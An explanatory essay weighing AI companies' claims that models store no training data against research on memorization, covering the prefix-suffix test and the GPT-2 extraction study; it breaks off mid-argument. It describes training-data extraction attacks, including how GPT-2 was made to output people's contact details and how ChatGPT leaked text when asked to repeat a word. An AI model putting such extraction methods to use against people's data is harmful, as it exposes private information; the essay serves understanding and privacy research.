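# Claims that AI models do not store their training data, and what extraction research found

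## How a trained model can hold text, and how researchers test for it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on large collections of text, including web pages, books, news articles and computer code. Image generators learn from pictures and captions in a broadly similar way. AI companies have told regulators, courts and the public that a trained model holds no copies of the data it learned from. Since 2020, computer scientists have tested such statements by getting models to output their training data, and have recovered news text, long stretches of novels, photographs and phone numbers.

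The question matters most for privacy and copyright. Carlini (2025), who led several of the first extraction studies, gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and then releases it. An attacker could query the model for one patient's medical details. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. They note that until November 2025 courts and litigants had paid little attention to the status of the model itself, as opposed to its training and outputs. Judging any of these disputes requires knowing what a model consists of and how it could contain text.

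### Weights, tokens and next-token training

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing nodes joined by connections of differing strength. Those strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The weights remain when training ends. The training text itself is stored separately by the developer, who can delete it without changing the model.

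Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) uses the example "once upon a". A model that learned from many fairy tales might give "time" a probability of 95% and divide the other 5% among the rest of its vocabulary, with a little for "midnight" if Poe's "The Raven" was in the data. A sampling procedure then picks one token and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer sequence. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Commercial chatbots usually draw at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

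During training, the network computes its probabilities in the same way at each position in a passage, and the training program looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is zero if the probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, which raises the probability of the token that occurred. It does this across the whole training set, often trillions of tokens.

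A model can learn to reproduce a passage even though no step in training explicitly saves text. Most of what the weights pick up is general, because an adjustment that helps with thousands of passages is reinforced thousands of times. But the penalty on a passage reaches zero only when the model gives each of its tokens probability 1, and a model that does this outputs the passage word for word. Training ends far from that point for most passages but very close to it for some.

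### A passage without a file

How close is close enough? The chance that a model outputs an exact 50-token passage, given the words before it, is the product of the 50 separate probabilities:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A product of 50 numbers below 1 shrinks fast, so small differences per token turn into enormous differences for the passage. (The average in the table is the geometric mean, the right kind of average for a product.)

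| Average probability per token | Chance of the exact 50-token passage |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 61% |
| 0.986 | about 50% |
| 0.95 | about 8% |
| 0.90 | about 0.5% |
| 0.50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.986, random sampling reproduces a 50-token passage about half the time. At 0.9 per token, it takes about 200 tries on average. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it reproduces the passage whenever each correct token is the most probable one. If every correct token had a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding would produce the passage every time, even though random sampling would almost never do so.

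Text that a model has never seen scores at or below the bottom row of the table. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) scored a book published in 2025 with a Meta Llama model whose training data ended earlier. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no 50-token passage reached a probability of 1 in 10¹⁵, or roughly 0.5 per token. When a model assigns a probability of 0.98 or 0.99 to token after token of a text, something specific to that text has shaped the model's weights.

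No part of the model file corresponds to the passage, however. A filesystem keeps each image in its own place on the disk, with an index of the places. In a neural network, as Cooper and Grimmelmann explain, what the model has learned is spread over many weights, and each weight contributes to many different outputs. There is no index, so nobody can open the file and list the texts it could reproduce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google researchers, states in a footnote that models do not contain "bit-wise or code-wise copies" of their training data, and then measures how often models output that data verbatim. The footnote is compatible with the measurements because it concerns only the format of what is in the weights, not what one can get back out.

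Models are often described as stores of statistical patterns. This is accurate, but a pattern can be as broad as the grammar of English or as narrow as one sentence. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learns enough patterns like this one has learned the book.

### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation, reconstruction

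Researchers use "memorization" as a technical term, and Lemley and Cooper stress that it does not imply that a model resembles a student preparing for an exam. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for a legal audience, say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when (1) one can reconstruct from the model (2) an exact or near-exact copy of (3) a substantial portion of (4) that specific piece.

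Each part narrows the term. The second leaves open how near "near-exact" has to be, and researchers draw that line differently from study to study. The third excludes stock phrases. The fourth excludes much of what makes these models useful. For example, Cooper and Grimmelmann show images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognizable and may well raise copyright problems, but the model had no such picture to copy. It combined things it had learned separately, which machine learning researchers call generalization.

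Memorization happens during training and is a property of the model's weights. Extraction is deliberately getting a model to output what it has memorized. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion memorized a photograph of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz during training. Researchers later extracted it by typing her name as a prompt, and the model produced a slightly grainy version of the photograph.

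Regurgitation is any output that nearly copies training data, whatever the user intended. Someone who asks a chatbot for the fifty US states in alphabetical order may receive a verbatim piece of training text and be happy with it. The *New York Times* alleges regurgitation of its articles in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It does not say in its complaint whether the people typing the prompts were trying to get copies. If they were, the outputs would also count as extraction.

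Reconstruction is the broadest of these routes from model to copy because it allows any method, including ones not yet invented. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate this with papyrus scrolls buried by the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE. The scrolls are too fragile to unroll, but scholars have recently begun to read them with X-ray tomography and machine learning. The text was there even when no one could read it. By this definition, a model has already memorized any training data that only a future technique could recover. Cooper and Grimmelmann also argue that such a model is a "copy" under copyright law, which is a separate and contested claim.

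### The prefix-and-suffix test

Nobody can read a passage directly off a model's weights, so researchers look for memorization in its outputs. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) formally defined the standard procedure, which has hardly changed since. The tester splits a passage known to be in the training data into an opening, called the prefix, and the remainder, called the suffix. The tester then prompts the model with the prefix and has it continue the text, usually with greedy decoding. If the continuation matches the suffix token for token, the passage counts as extractable.

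"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" gives the example of a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If a model trained on that set is given "My phone number is" and its most likely continuation is "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

Real tests use longer strings. Carlini and colleagues required a match of 50 tokens, which averaged 127 characters or about 25 words in their data, well over the length of a typical English sentence. A 50-token prefix with a 50-token suffix became the usual setting, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), although some studies use other lengths. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still describes prefix-and-suffix extraction as the common way to measure memorization. With an open-weight model, one whose weights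 anyone can download, software can compute the exact probability of the suffix in a single pass, without waiting for the model to produce it. This allows finer measurements than whether the passage appeared.

### Why a successful extraction is proof

If the prompt held only the prefix, the suffix must have come from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann write that "there is nowhere else it could be," and they quote Carlini on the Lotz photograph: "the only possible explanation is that the model has somewhere internally stored" it. Chance does not explain the suffix, given the numbers in the table above.

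Predictable text is a more serious problem for these tests, because a capable model can continue a run of consecutive numbers or a stock legal phrase without having been trained on the document. To control for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a GPT-Neo model trained on the dataset the prompts came from and to a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on a different collection of web text. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, GPT-Neo completed 40% and GPT-2 about 6%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

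Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned this sanity check into a calibrated test. They used OLMo 2 32B because its training set is public, so they could tell which texts it had been trained on. They drew 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated before the end of training and 5,000 from entries dated after it, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and counted how often it continued the passage exactly. When only the next 10 tokens had to match, the model completed 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which served as the false-positive rate. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. When the next 50 tokens had to match, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% rested on a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

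The prompt must also not give the answer away. ChatGPT will repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek* on request, but Cooper and Grimmelmann found that it would also repeat a parody they had written about spices and a diner. The same error is harder to spot when a computer searches for a short, odd-looking prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence. One study found such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take, and counted this as evidence of memorization. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues repeated that result with the model Llama 2 13B, then did the same with a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training had ended.

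Some researchers conclude from cases like these that extraction is generally unreliable evidence of memorization, because models can complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that those studies failed to account for near-duplicates of the supposedly unseen passages in the training data, and that a matched control accounts for any remaining predictability. The sceptics' objection is reasonable for short strings, which a fair number of published results rely on. But when a model produces an exact match of 50 tokens of distinctive prose that was not in the prompt, the controls make any explanation other than memorization very unlikely.

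### Why a failed extraction proves little

A failed test shows only that one prompt, with one way of choosing tokens, did not produce an exact match. The passage may still be in the weights, and tests can miss it in several well-documented ways.

A test may fail to extract memorized text because the prefix is too short. When Carlini and colleagues gave a 6-billion-parameter model 50 tokens of context, they could extract 33% of the sequences in their weighted sample. With 450 tokens and the same weights, they could extract 65%.

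Greedy decoding can also miss text that a model is able to reproduce. Hayes and colleagues traced one case token by token in the open model Pythia 12B. The model's continuation matched the original for 36 tokens, but the correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose another and the continuation never returned to the original. The standard test counts this as a failure, although random sampling produces the complete 50-token suffix 16.2% of the time.

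Tests that require an exact match don't count a paragraph as extracted if even one word differs. A chatbot's conversational training or a filter on its outputs can also keep memorized text from reaching the tester. Cooper and Grimmelmann know of no method that guarantees a model has not memorized something it trained on.

All these errors push the count down, so researchers usually treat measured rates as lower bounds on what a model has memorized. But tests on very short strings can overestimate memorization, as the Wikipedia experiment showed, and a rate from a sample loaded with repeated passages, such as the 33% and 65% above, does not apply to the training set as a whole. The bound also describes what the weights contain, not what an ordinary user will see, because the tester prompts the model with a real piece of the training data, which most users and most attackers do not have. Carlini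 and colleagues remark that an attacker will probably never obtain a string that comes out only after an exact 100-token prompt.

The size of the gap depends partly on how memorization is defined. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. By this comparison, 68.5% of the novel had left a detectable trace in the weights, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Some of the remaining passages have probabilities so small that sampling them would take longer than the age of the universe. The researchers could detect the trace only because they already had the book and could score its text. The trace is good evidence that the passages influenced the weights, but much weaker evidence of a copy under the four-part definition, which depends on whether someone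 could get the text back out.

### Facts and web pages

Memorization concerns the wording of a particular document, so a correct answer is not in itself a sign of it. A model's training data states that Paris is the capital of France in many different sentences, and when the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris," the answer can't be traced to any one of them. Similarly, a model can give the plot of a novel without being able to reproduce a page of it.

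Storing a fact is hard to distinguish from storing text when the fact is a unique string, such as a phone number. A phone number is only a few tokens long, but a random ten-digit number has ten billion possible values, so a model that completes the right one is unlikely to have guessed it. The rarity of such a string is evidence of memorization, as length is for prose.

Many chatbots can search the web while they answer, and the software around the model fetches pages and places their text in the prompt. If the chatbot then quotes one of those pages word for word, the words came from the prompt, as in the *Star Trek* case, and the output is not evidence about the weights. It may still raise separate copyright questions. Testers can rule out web retrieval by running an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection, or by switching search off in a commercial product. They can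 also check dates, because a verbatim quotation from an article published after a model's training ended cannot have come from its weights.

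## What companies and commentators said

Before researchers had extracted text from any large language model, OpenAI told US officials what its models would and would not reproduce. It did so in its *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence*, which answered a request that the US Patent and Trademark Office published on 30 October 2019. The company argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. It wrote that AI systems pick up patterns from works made by people and draw on them to produce new material.

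OpenAI hedged its claim about outputs, writing that "well-constructed" systems "generally do not regenerate" any nontrivial part of a training work unaltered and that an infringing output would be an "unlikely accidental outcome." A footnote attributes such failures to overfitting and compares an overfitted model to a program that can repeat sentences it has heard but cannot form new ones. In this comparison, memorizing and learning are alternatives, but next-token training produces both in the same network, so a model that writes fluent new sentences may also have memorized sentences from its training data.

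The comment also says, without a hedge, that nobody who wants to read a particular web page from the training data "can do so by studying the AI system or its outputs." This mattered to OpenAI's legal argument because one of the fair use factors depends on how much of a work becomes accessible to the public. The claim is also easier to test than the hedged one, since a defender can always reply that a model that regurgitates its training data was not well constructed. But OpenAI offered GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from over 8 million documents, as its own example of a modern system. GPT-2 became the first large model from which researchers extracted training text.

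### The 2023 filings to the Copyright Office

The most quoted statements come from a US Copyright Office inquiry into AI. Initial comments were due on 30 October 2023 and replies on 6 December, and the office received more than 10,000 in total, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Study* page. The companies did not deny that training involves copying. Google wrote that if developers could train without making copies, "there would be no copyright questions here." The companies and publishers disagreed about what remains in the model after training. If the weights contain copies, anyone who copies or distributes them may be copying the works too.

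OpenAI wrote that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from." Google wrote that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model in any format. News/Media Alliance (2023), a trade association of American publishers, quoted and disputed both statements in its reply. The U.S. Copyright Office's report on its inquiry, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, also quotes OpenAI, which attributed the contrary view to a "common and unfortunate misperception of the technology" and described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships.

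Both companies qualified these sentences in the same filings. A footnote to the Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) collects the passages. One page after its denial, OpenAI called verbatim repetition of training data "a bug to be corrected, rather than a feature to be pursued," and said it had taken numerous measures to reduce it. Google accepted that models can "occasionally, despite the best efforts of their developers," output existing expression. OpenAI went further in its own reply comments. It wrote that a language model can "on rare occasions" memorize training data and, as in the prefix-and-suffix test, output a verbatim excerpt when prompted with a different portion of the same data.

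OpenAI's reason for expecting duplication to be unlikely was that its models "do not have access to training information after they have learned from it." The premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion, because a model that has memorized a passage can reproduce it without access to the original file.

Anthropic (2023), the developer of Claude, was more careful. It wrote that parameters, "not the content itself, compose the model," and that models like Claude "are not designed to copy copyrightable subject matter directly into the model." The second statement is about design rather than results, and Anthropic accepted a page later that a model may still memorize parts of its training data "in more limited circumstances." Its listed countermeasures included removing duplicates from the training data and filtering outputs. It also rejected the idea that neural networks simply memorize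 documents and stitch them together, citing its own research, which finds that general concepts "may" drive a model's behavior. That research is good evidence that models do more than memorize, but it has little bearing on how much they memorize.

According to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*, Meta argued in its filing that models learn patterns and relationships and do not store copyrighted data. The Copyright Office reports that Meta also cited a study, Carlini and colleagues' *Quantifying Memorization*, in which one language model had memorized about 1% of its training data. The Office points out that the study found *at least* 1%, for the model GPT-J 6B, so Meta had presented a lower bound as an estimate. The training set holds more than 200 million documents, so even the lower bound corresponds to the text of about two million of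 them. The Office commented that one percent "may not be trivial."

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, relied on the same study. It wrote in *Comments of a16z* (2023) that models "are not vast warehouses of copyrighted material" and called any suggestion otherwise "a plain misunderstanding of the technology." It added that even researchers using "sophisticated attacks" had shown "extremely small rates of memorization." A footnote puts the rate at roughly 1% and attributes this figure to models trained on deduplicated data, but GPT-J's training set contained duplicates.

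Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, in a joint filing, mostly described how the technology works. In the passage that News/Media Alliance quotes, they explain that software turns words into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers carrying information about its meaning and its relationships to other words. This description is accurate, but it would be true however much of its training data a model memorized. News/Media Alliance cites Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, among those who argued that training takes only elements that copyright does not protect.

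A year earlier, Stability AI's head, Emad Mostaque, had described the same technology very differently. In a September 2022 podcast interview quoted in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), he said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that "can re-create any of those." Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because no experiment has come close to recovering every training image from Stable Diffusion. But it shows that not all developers spoke of learning and patterns when addressing a friendlier audience.

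Trade bodies and advocacy groups made similar points. The software industry association BSA wrote that a well-designed model trained on enough data should "never (or only in the rarest of circumstances)" produce output substantially similar to a specific work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit that does not sell AI models, also called the memorization of specific documents "a bug, not a feature."

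### Later statements

The *New York Times* filed its complaint in December 2023 and included outputs that closely matched its articles. In January 2024 OpenAI responded publicly that regurgitation was "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero." It also accused the newspaper of using "deceptive prompts" that contained sections of the articles, and wrote, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way." That may well be right, and it is relevant to how much harm the outputs cause. But including the opening of an article in a prompt doesn't explain where the rest of the text came from.

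By March 2025 OpenAI was emphasizing how its models behave. MacRumors' *OpenAI Calls on U.S. Government to Let It Freely Use Copyrighted Material* (2025) reported that the company had sent proposals for the government's AI Action Plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The submission, quoted by TechSpot, describes models as "trained to not replicate works for consumption by the public." This description is easier to defend than the 2023 sentence because it would still be true if a company trained a chatbot to decline requests for a novel that remained recoverable from the weights.

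Flat denials continued, however. At a meeting of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, one speaker called it a "fundamental" point that "there are no copies of training data in the model." In a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought over the chatbot Gemini, Google has told the Court of Justice of the European Union that Gemini does not store or retrieve copies of articles. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority reached a related conclusion about personal data, which carried more weight because it came from a regulator.

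### Three claims and what would refute them

These statements make three claims that people often conflate, but different evidence counts against each. The existence claim is that a model contains no copy of its training data. The size claim is that a model is too small to hold its training data. The rarity claim is that models do reproduce training data, but only as a rare fault or under abnormal use.

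| Speaker and date | Audience | Wording or argument | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, answering a request of October 2019 | US patent office | "generally do not regenerate" | Rarity |
| OpenAI, October 2023 | US Copyright Office | "do not store copies" | Existence |
| Google, October 2023 | US Copyright Office | "no copy of the training data" | Existence |
| Anthropic, October 2023 | US Copyright Office | "not the content itself"; "more limited circumstances" | Existence, then rarity |
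| Meta, October 2023 | US Copyright Office | Patterns are learned, data is not stored; about 1% memorized | Existence and rarity |
| Andreessen Horowitz, October 2023 | US Copyright Office | "not vast warehouses"; "extremely small rates" | Rarity |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | The public | "a rare bug" | Rarity |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | White House | "trained to not replicate works" | Rarity |
| Google, in the Like Company case | EU Court of Justice | Gemini does not store or retrieve copies | Existence |
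| Stability AI | Courts | The model file is too small | Size |

Google's sentence allows no exceptions, so a single example can refute the existence claim. The example has to be a substantial and distinctive piece of training data that the model outputs without having been given it in the prompt. The claim could still hold after such an example only if "copy" meant an intact file. Nobody disputes that models contain no copies in that sense, but this wouldn't help a regulator who wants to know whether a patient's records or an author's chapters can be recovered from the model.

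According to Mostaque's figures, the training images were 50,000 times larger than the model, so the model could not hold all of them intact. Someone would have to recover essentially the whole training set to refute that. Stability AI's file-size argument depends on the further claim that the model holds none of them, which a handful of recovered images is enough to disprove.

The claim that models rarely reproduce their training data is the hardest of the three to refute, because a single example cannot disprove it and the people making it seldom say what they are counting. They could mean the share of the training data that is extractable, the share of one particular book, or the share of ordinary conversations in which a user receives copied text. These rates can differ enormously for the same model. A company could truthfully report that one conversation in a million contains regurgitated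 text while a patient tester recovers most of a bestseller. Refuting the claim requires a representative sample, a stated denominator and, for the "abnormal use" version, prompts that ordinary people would type. Meta's evidence in court that its model would output at most 50 words of the plaintiffs' books was a rarity claim that included a number, so it could at least be checked.

The claim that models do not store their training data also conflicts with the claim that regurgitation is a rare bug. If a model even rarely regurgitates text that was not in the prompt, that text must have come from its weights, so the first claim cannot be literally true. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each made both claims in the same document. A charitable reader will take the denials as a loose way of saying that a model is not an archive. Whether the denials were honest depends on what each company knew at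 the time.

### The publishers' replies

On 6 December 2023, the publishers' group News/Media Alliance replied that the OpenAI and Google statements were "misleading or, at best, wishful thinking." Its best argument was that a model that can output an article word for word behaves as if it had kept the article, whatever the technical process. It attached examples of models reproducing news stories. It could also point to a study published about a week earlier, in which researchers mainly from Google DeepMind got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data by asking it to repeat a word forever.

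In response to the companies' safeguards, the association argued that an output filter stops text the model would otherwise produce, so the need for a filter is evidence that the text can be recovered from the model. It wrote that, from a copyright perspective, it was not enough to expect language models "to cover their tracks better."

Universal Music Group supplied evidence against the claim that models reproduce training data rarely, and only under "abnormal use". In a lawsuit against Anthropic, it and other music publishers listed 500 instances in which, they said, "simply asking for the lyrics" of a popular song produced a nearly identical copy, which requires no adversarial skill. Popular lyrics appear on many websites and are among the texts a model is most likely to memorize, so the 500 instances cannot be used to estimate how often models reproduce training data in general.

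Other arguments in the replies were weaker. News/Media Alliance suggested that turning words into tokens and lists of numbers "may be a novel form of memorization," but every text goes through that step, including text the model will never be able to reproduce. The association also cited the "reversal curse," the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that run from B to A. GPT-4, for example, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who her son was. A model could have this limitation without being able to recite any sentence about either person.

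The Association of American Publishers overstated its case, much as the companies had. It wrote that training "solely extracts the exact expressive choices" of authors and that models can "easily" reproduce works "in whole or part." If training captured only exact wording, models could not answer questions phrased in a new way or translate a letter they had never seen. As of December 2023, nobody had published an extraction of a whole modern novel from a language model. The association had better support for calling memorization an inherent characteristic of these models, and for observing that companies that dismissed verbatim output as an insignificant error conceded in the same filings that they had to work to prevent it.

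### The case for the companies' wording

The companies were right that weights are not a database. Unlike a database, a model cannot reliably return the record one asks for, or list, correct or delete individual records. No known method recovers most of a model's training text. The study that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz cited put the share for GPT-J at about 1%, which is a lower bound but still far from everything. Companies had good reason to correct the claim, heard in 2023, that ChatGPT "stores" the internet. Like calling a model a collection of copies, it gives people the badly wrong impression that every document is in the model and can be retrieved with the right prompt.

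Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has studied memorization with Cooper and has represented Stability AI and Meta in copyright cases, gave The Atlantic a more refined version of this defense. He was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only "a set of instructions" for producing one on request. If it contains only instructions, a copy doesn't exist until somebody runs the model. The difference may matter legally, but it matters much less for privacy, because a person whose phone number comes out of a model is no better off if the model held only instructions for producing it.

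The argument that models contain only numbers and statistics is less persuasive, because every digital file is a long string of numbers. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of the JPEG format, which represents a photograph as coefficients for a series of waves. Nothing in the file looks like a picture until software decodes it. Statistical relationships can also encode a specific text. The Office describes a test in which researchers prompted Meta's Llama 3 with the first word of Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." The model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and each word after that more than 90%. Together, those probabilities mean the model would produce the complete sentence at least one time in seven. Chomsky's sentence is too widely quoted to be traced to one document, but the mechanism is the same for a paragraph that appears in only one book.

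The defensible part of the companies' position is therefore that most of the training data cannot be recovered from the model. OpenAI and Google could have written that in 2023, and their own qualifications came close to it, but their widely quoted sentences made the claim about all of the training data.

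## GPT-2: the first large extraction from a language model

### The belief about overfitting

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data of the same kind. Developers check for this by keeping some text out of training and comparing the model's average loss, or prediction error, on that text with its average loss on the training text. A large gap suggests memorization. Many people in the field also assumed that a model with almost no gap has memorized almost nothing.

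GPT-2 seemed unlikely to have memorized much of its training data. OpenAI trained it for about 12 passes over its web text, and its training loss ended only about 10% below its loss on new text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used GPT-2 as an example in its response to the same patent office inquiry that OpenAI answered. Kit Walsh wrote in EFF's *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020) that the output "typically is text that has never been seen before." Walsh also wrote, about tools trained on many works in general, that the copying of any one work was likely to be "at most, de minimis," meaning too slight to matter legally.

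*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) had already shown formally that overfitting is enough to let an attacker work out whether a given record was in the training data, but that such attacks can also succeed without it.

### Planted secrets and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested small models by planting secrets in their training data. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters to predict the text one character at a time. They stopped training before the model overfitted. When they entered "My social security number is 078-", the model completed the number.

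To measure degrees of memorization, they defined a quantity called exposure. The tester draws a secret at random from a known set of possibilities, such as all nine-digit numbers, and plants it. After training, the tester ranks every possible secret by the probability the model gives it:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

In one test the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017." The model ranked that number first among a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so its exposure was log₂ of a billion minus log₂ of 1, or about 30, the highest possible value. If the number had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20. A number that was not in the training data would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

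A secret with maximum exposure may still never appear in ordinary use. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed a number beginning with 2. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search algorithm that recovered a planted nine-digit number with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

They also tested whether overfitting was responsible by training a model on a twentieth of the news text, so that it would overfit quickly. Its performance on new text was best after 10 passes and then got worse. Exposure peaked at the same point, so the model had memorized the secret while it was still getting better at new text. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not prevent the memorization, but differential privacy did. This training method limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random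 noise. In these tests it made training 10 to 100 times slower and the model somewhat less accurate.

In a side experiment relevant to the size claim, they rounded the weights until the model took up about 0.6 megabytes, roughly a third the size of its compressed training text. They could still extract the planted number, although the model was now far too small to hold the whole text.

The results on real data were mixed. The researchers looked for ten credit card and social security numbers in models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees, and extracted three. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which had learned from billions of word sequences. Rare planted phrases left no measurable trace in it, and even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low to extract. It was still reasonable to think that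 a large enough dataset would keep a model from memorizing any single item.

### How the GPT-2 attack worked

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, December 2020) reported an attack on a large model, GPT-2, that used no planted secrets. The team included researchers from Google and OpenAI. *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* (AIhub, 2021), written by some of the same researchers, explains that such an attack is harder than recovering a known sentence because the attacker does not know in advance what to look for. The team chose GPT-2 because its training text came from the public web, which limited the harm, and because OpenAI had never released the dataset, so they could not accidentally use it to guide the attack.

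The researchers first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, in three equal batches. They gave it no text to continue in the first two batches, but in the second they flattened its next-token probabilities for the first 20 tokens so that the samples would start in more varied ways. For the third, they prompted it with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages they had collected separately.

The team then had to pick out the samples that GPT-2 had probably memorized. High probability alone was a poor guide, because GPT-2 also assigned it to repeated phrases like "I love you" and to the numbers from 1 to 100. The team therefore compared GPT-2's score for each sample with a second measure of how predictable the text was, such as its size after compression with the program zlib. Zlib shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing, but not a distinctive news item. Memorization is therefore a likely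 explanation when a sample compresses poorly but GPT-2 gives it a very high probability. The team also compared GPT-2's score with the scores from smaller versions of the model, and with its score for the same text in lower case.

The team sorted each of three batches of samples in six ways, producing 18 ranked lists. They took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each list and searched the web for exact matches to these 1,800 candidates. OpenAI then searched the original training data for all 1,800 and confirmed 604 distinct memorized samples, or 33.5% of the candidates. The best combination was web prompts sorted with the help of zlib, where 67% of candidates were memorized, compared with 9% for unprompted samples sorted by probability alone. The team acknowledged that OpenAI's search could produce some false positives because it looked for short overlapping runs close together instead of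 one unbroken match.

### What came out

Much of the recovered text was mundane. The largest categories were news (109 samples), log files and error reports (79), and software licenses and similar notices (54), and many such texts are widely copied online. But 46 samples named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* shows GPT-2 producing a real person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address when prompted with "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg...". The details were already online, but Carlini and colleagues argue that the output could still cause harm, because the person had shared them as the contact for a software project and GPT-2 could reproduce them anywhere.

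GPT-2 also put memorized names in false statements. One sample was a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013, but it named someone killed in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the murderer.

Some of the material came from a single training document, including the usernames of six people in an online chat and a random 128-bit identifier that nobody could have guessed. The researchers list nine random-looking strings, between 10 and 87 characters long, that each occurred in only one document. GPT-2 would still have processed each string more than once, because OpenAI trained it for about 12 passes over the data and some strings were repeated within their document. One string appeared 311 times in its document. The 87-character string appeared 10 times, so the model would have processed it about 120 times.

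The samples were short because the team had fixed their length. When the team had the model continue one snippet of source code, they recovered a complete file of 1,450 lines, verbatim. They also found text that had since disappeared from the web pages it came from. These outputs are enough to refute the claim that GPT-2 does not store its training data. They are also hard to reconcile with what OpenAI told the patent office, that nobody could read a web page from the training data by studying a system's outputs.

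### Why a small average gap proves little

GPT-2 memorized the extracted text even though it had hardly overfitted. This is possible because the test for overfitting compares the average loss on training data with the average loss on held-out data. Suppose GPT-2 had memorized 80,000 of its 8 million training documents perfectly, so that its loss on them was zero. If the documents were of similar length, its average training loss would fall by only about 1%, well within the 10% gap that OpenAI observed. Carlini and colleagues wrote that some training examples have "anomalously low losses" even though the average looks normal. They left open why a model memorizes those examples and not others.

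Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, had already proposed a reason why accurate models might need to memorize. His argument concerns classifiers, which attach labels such as "bird" to images. Pictures of birds fall into many subgroups by species, angle and setting. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so many will appear exactly once in a training set.

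Suppose a training set of n pictures contains only one picture from a particular subgroup. If that subgroup makes up about 1 in n of all pictures, similar ones will probably turn up later, and memorizing the label will help the model classify them. If the subgroup is far rarer, memorizing the label is useless. A single example is not enough to determine which case applies. In a long-tailed dataset, the useful one-off examples are common enough that ignoring them would reduce accuracy, so the most accurate strategy is to fit all one-off examples, including those that never help.

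Feldman turned this into an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

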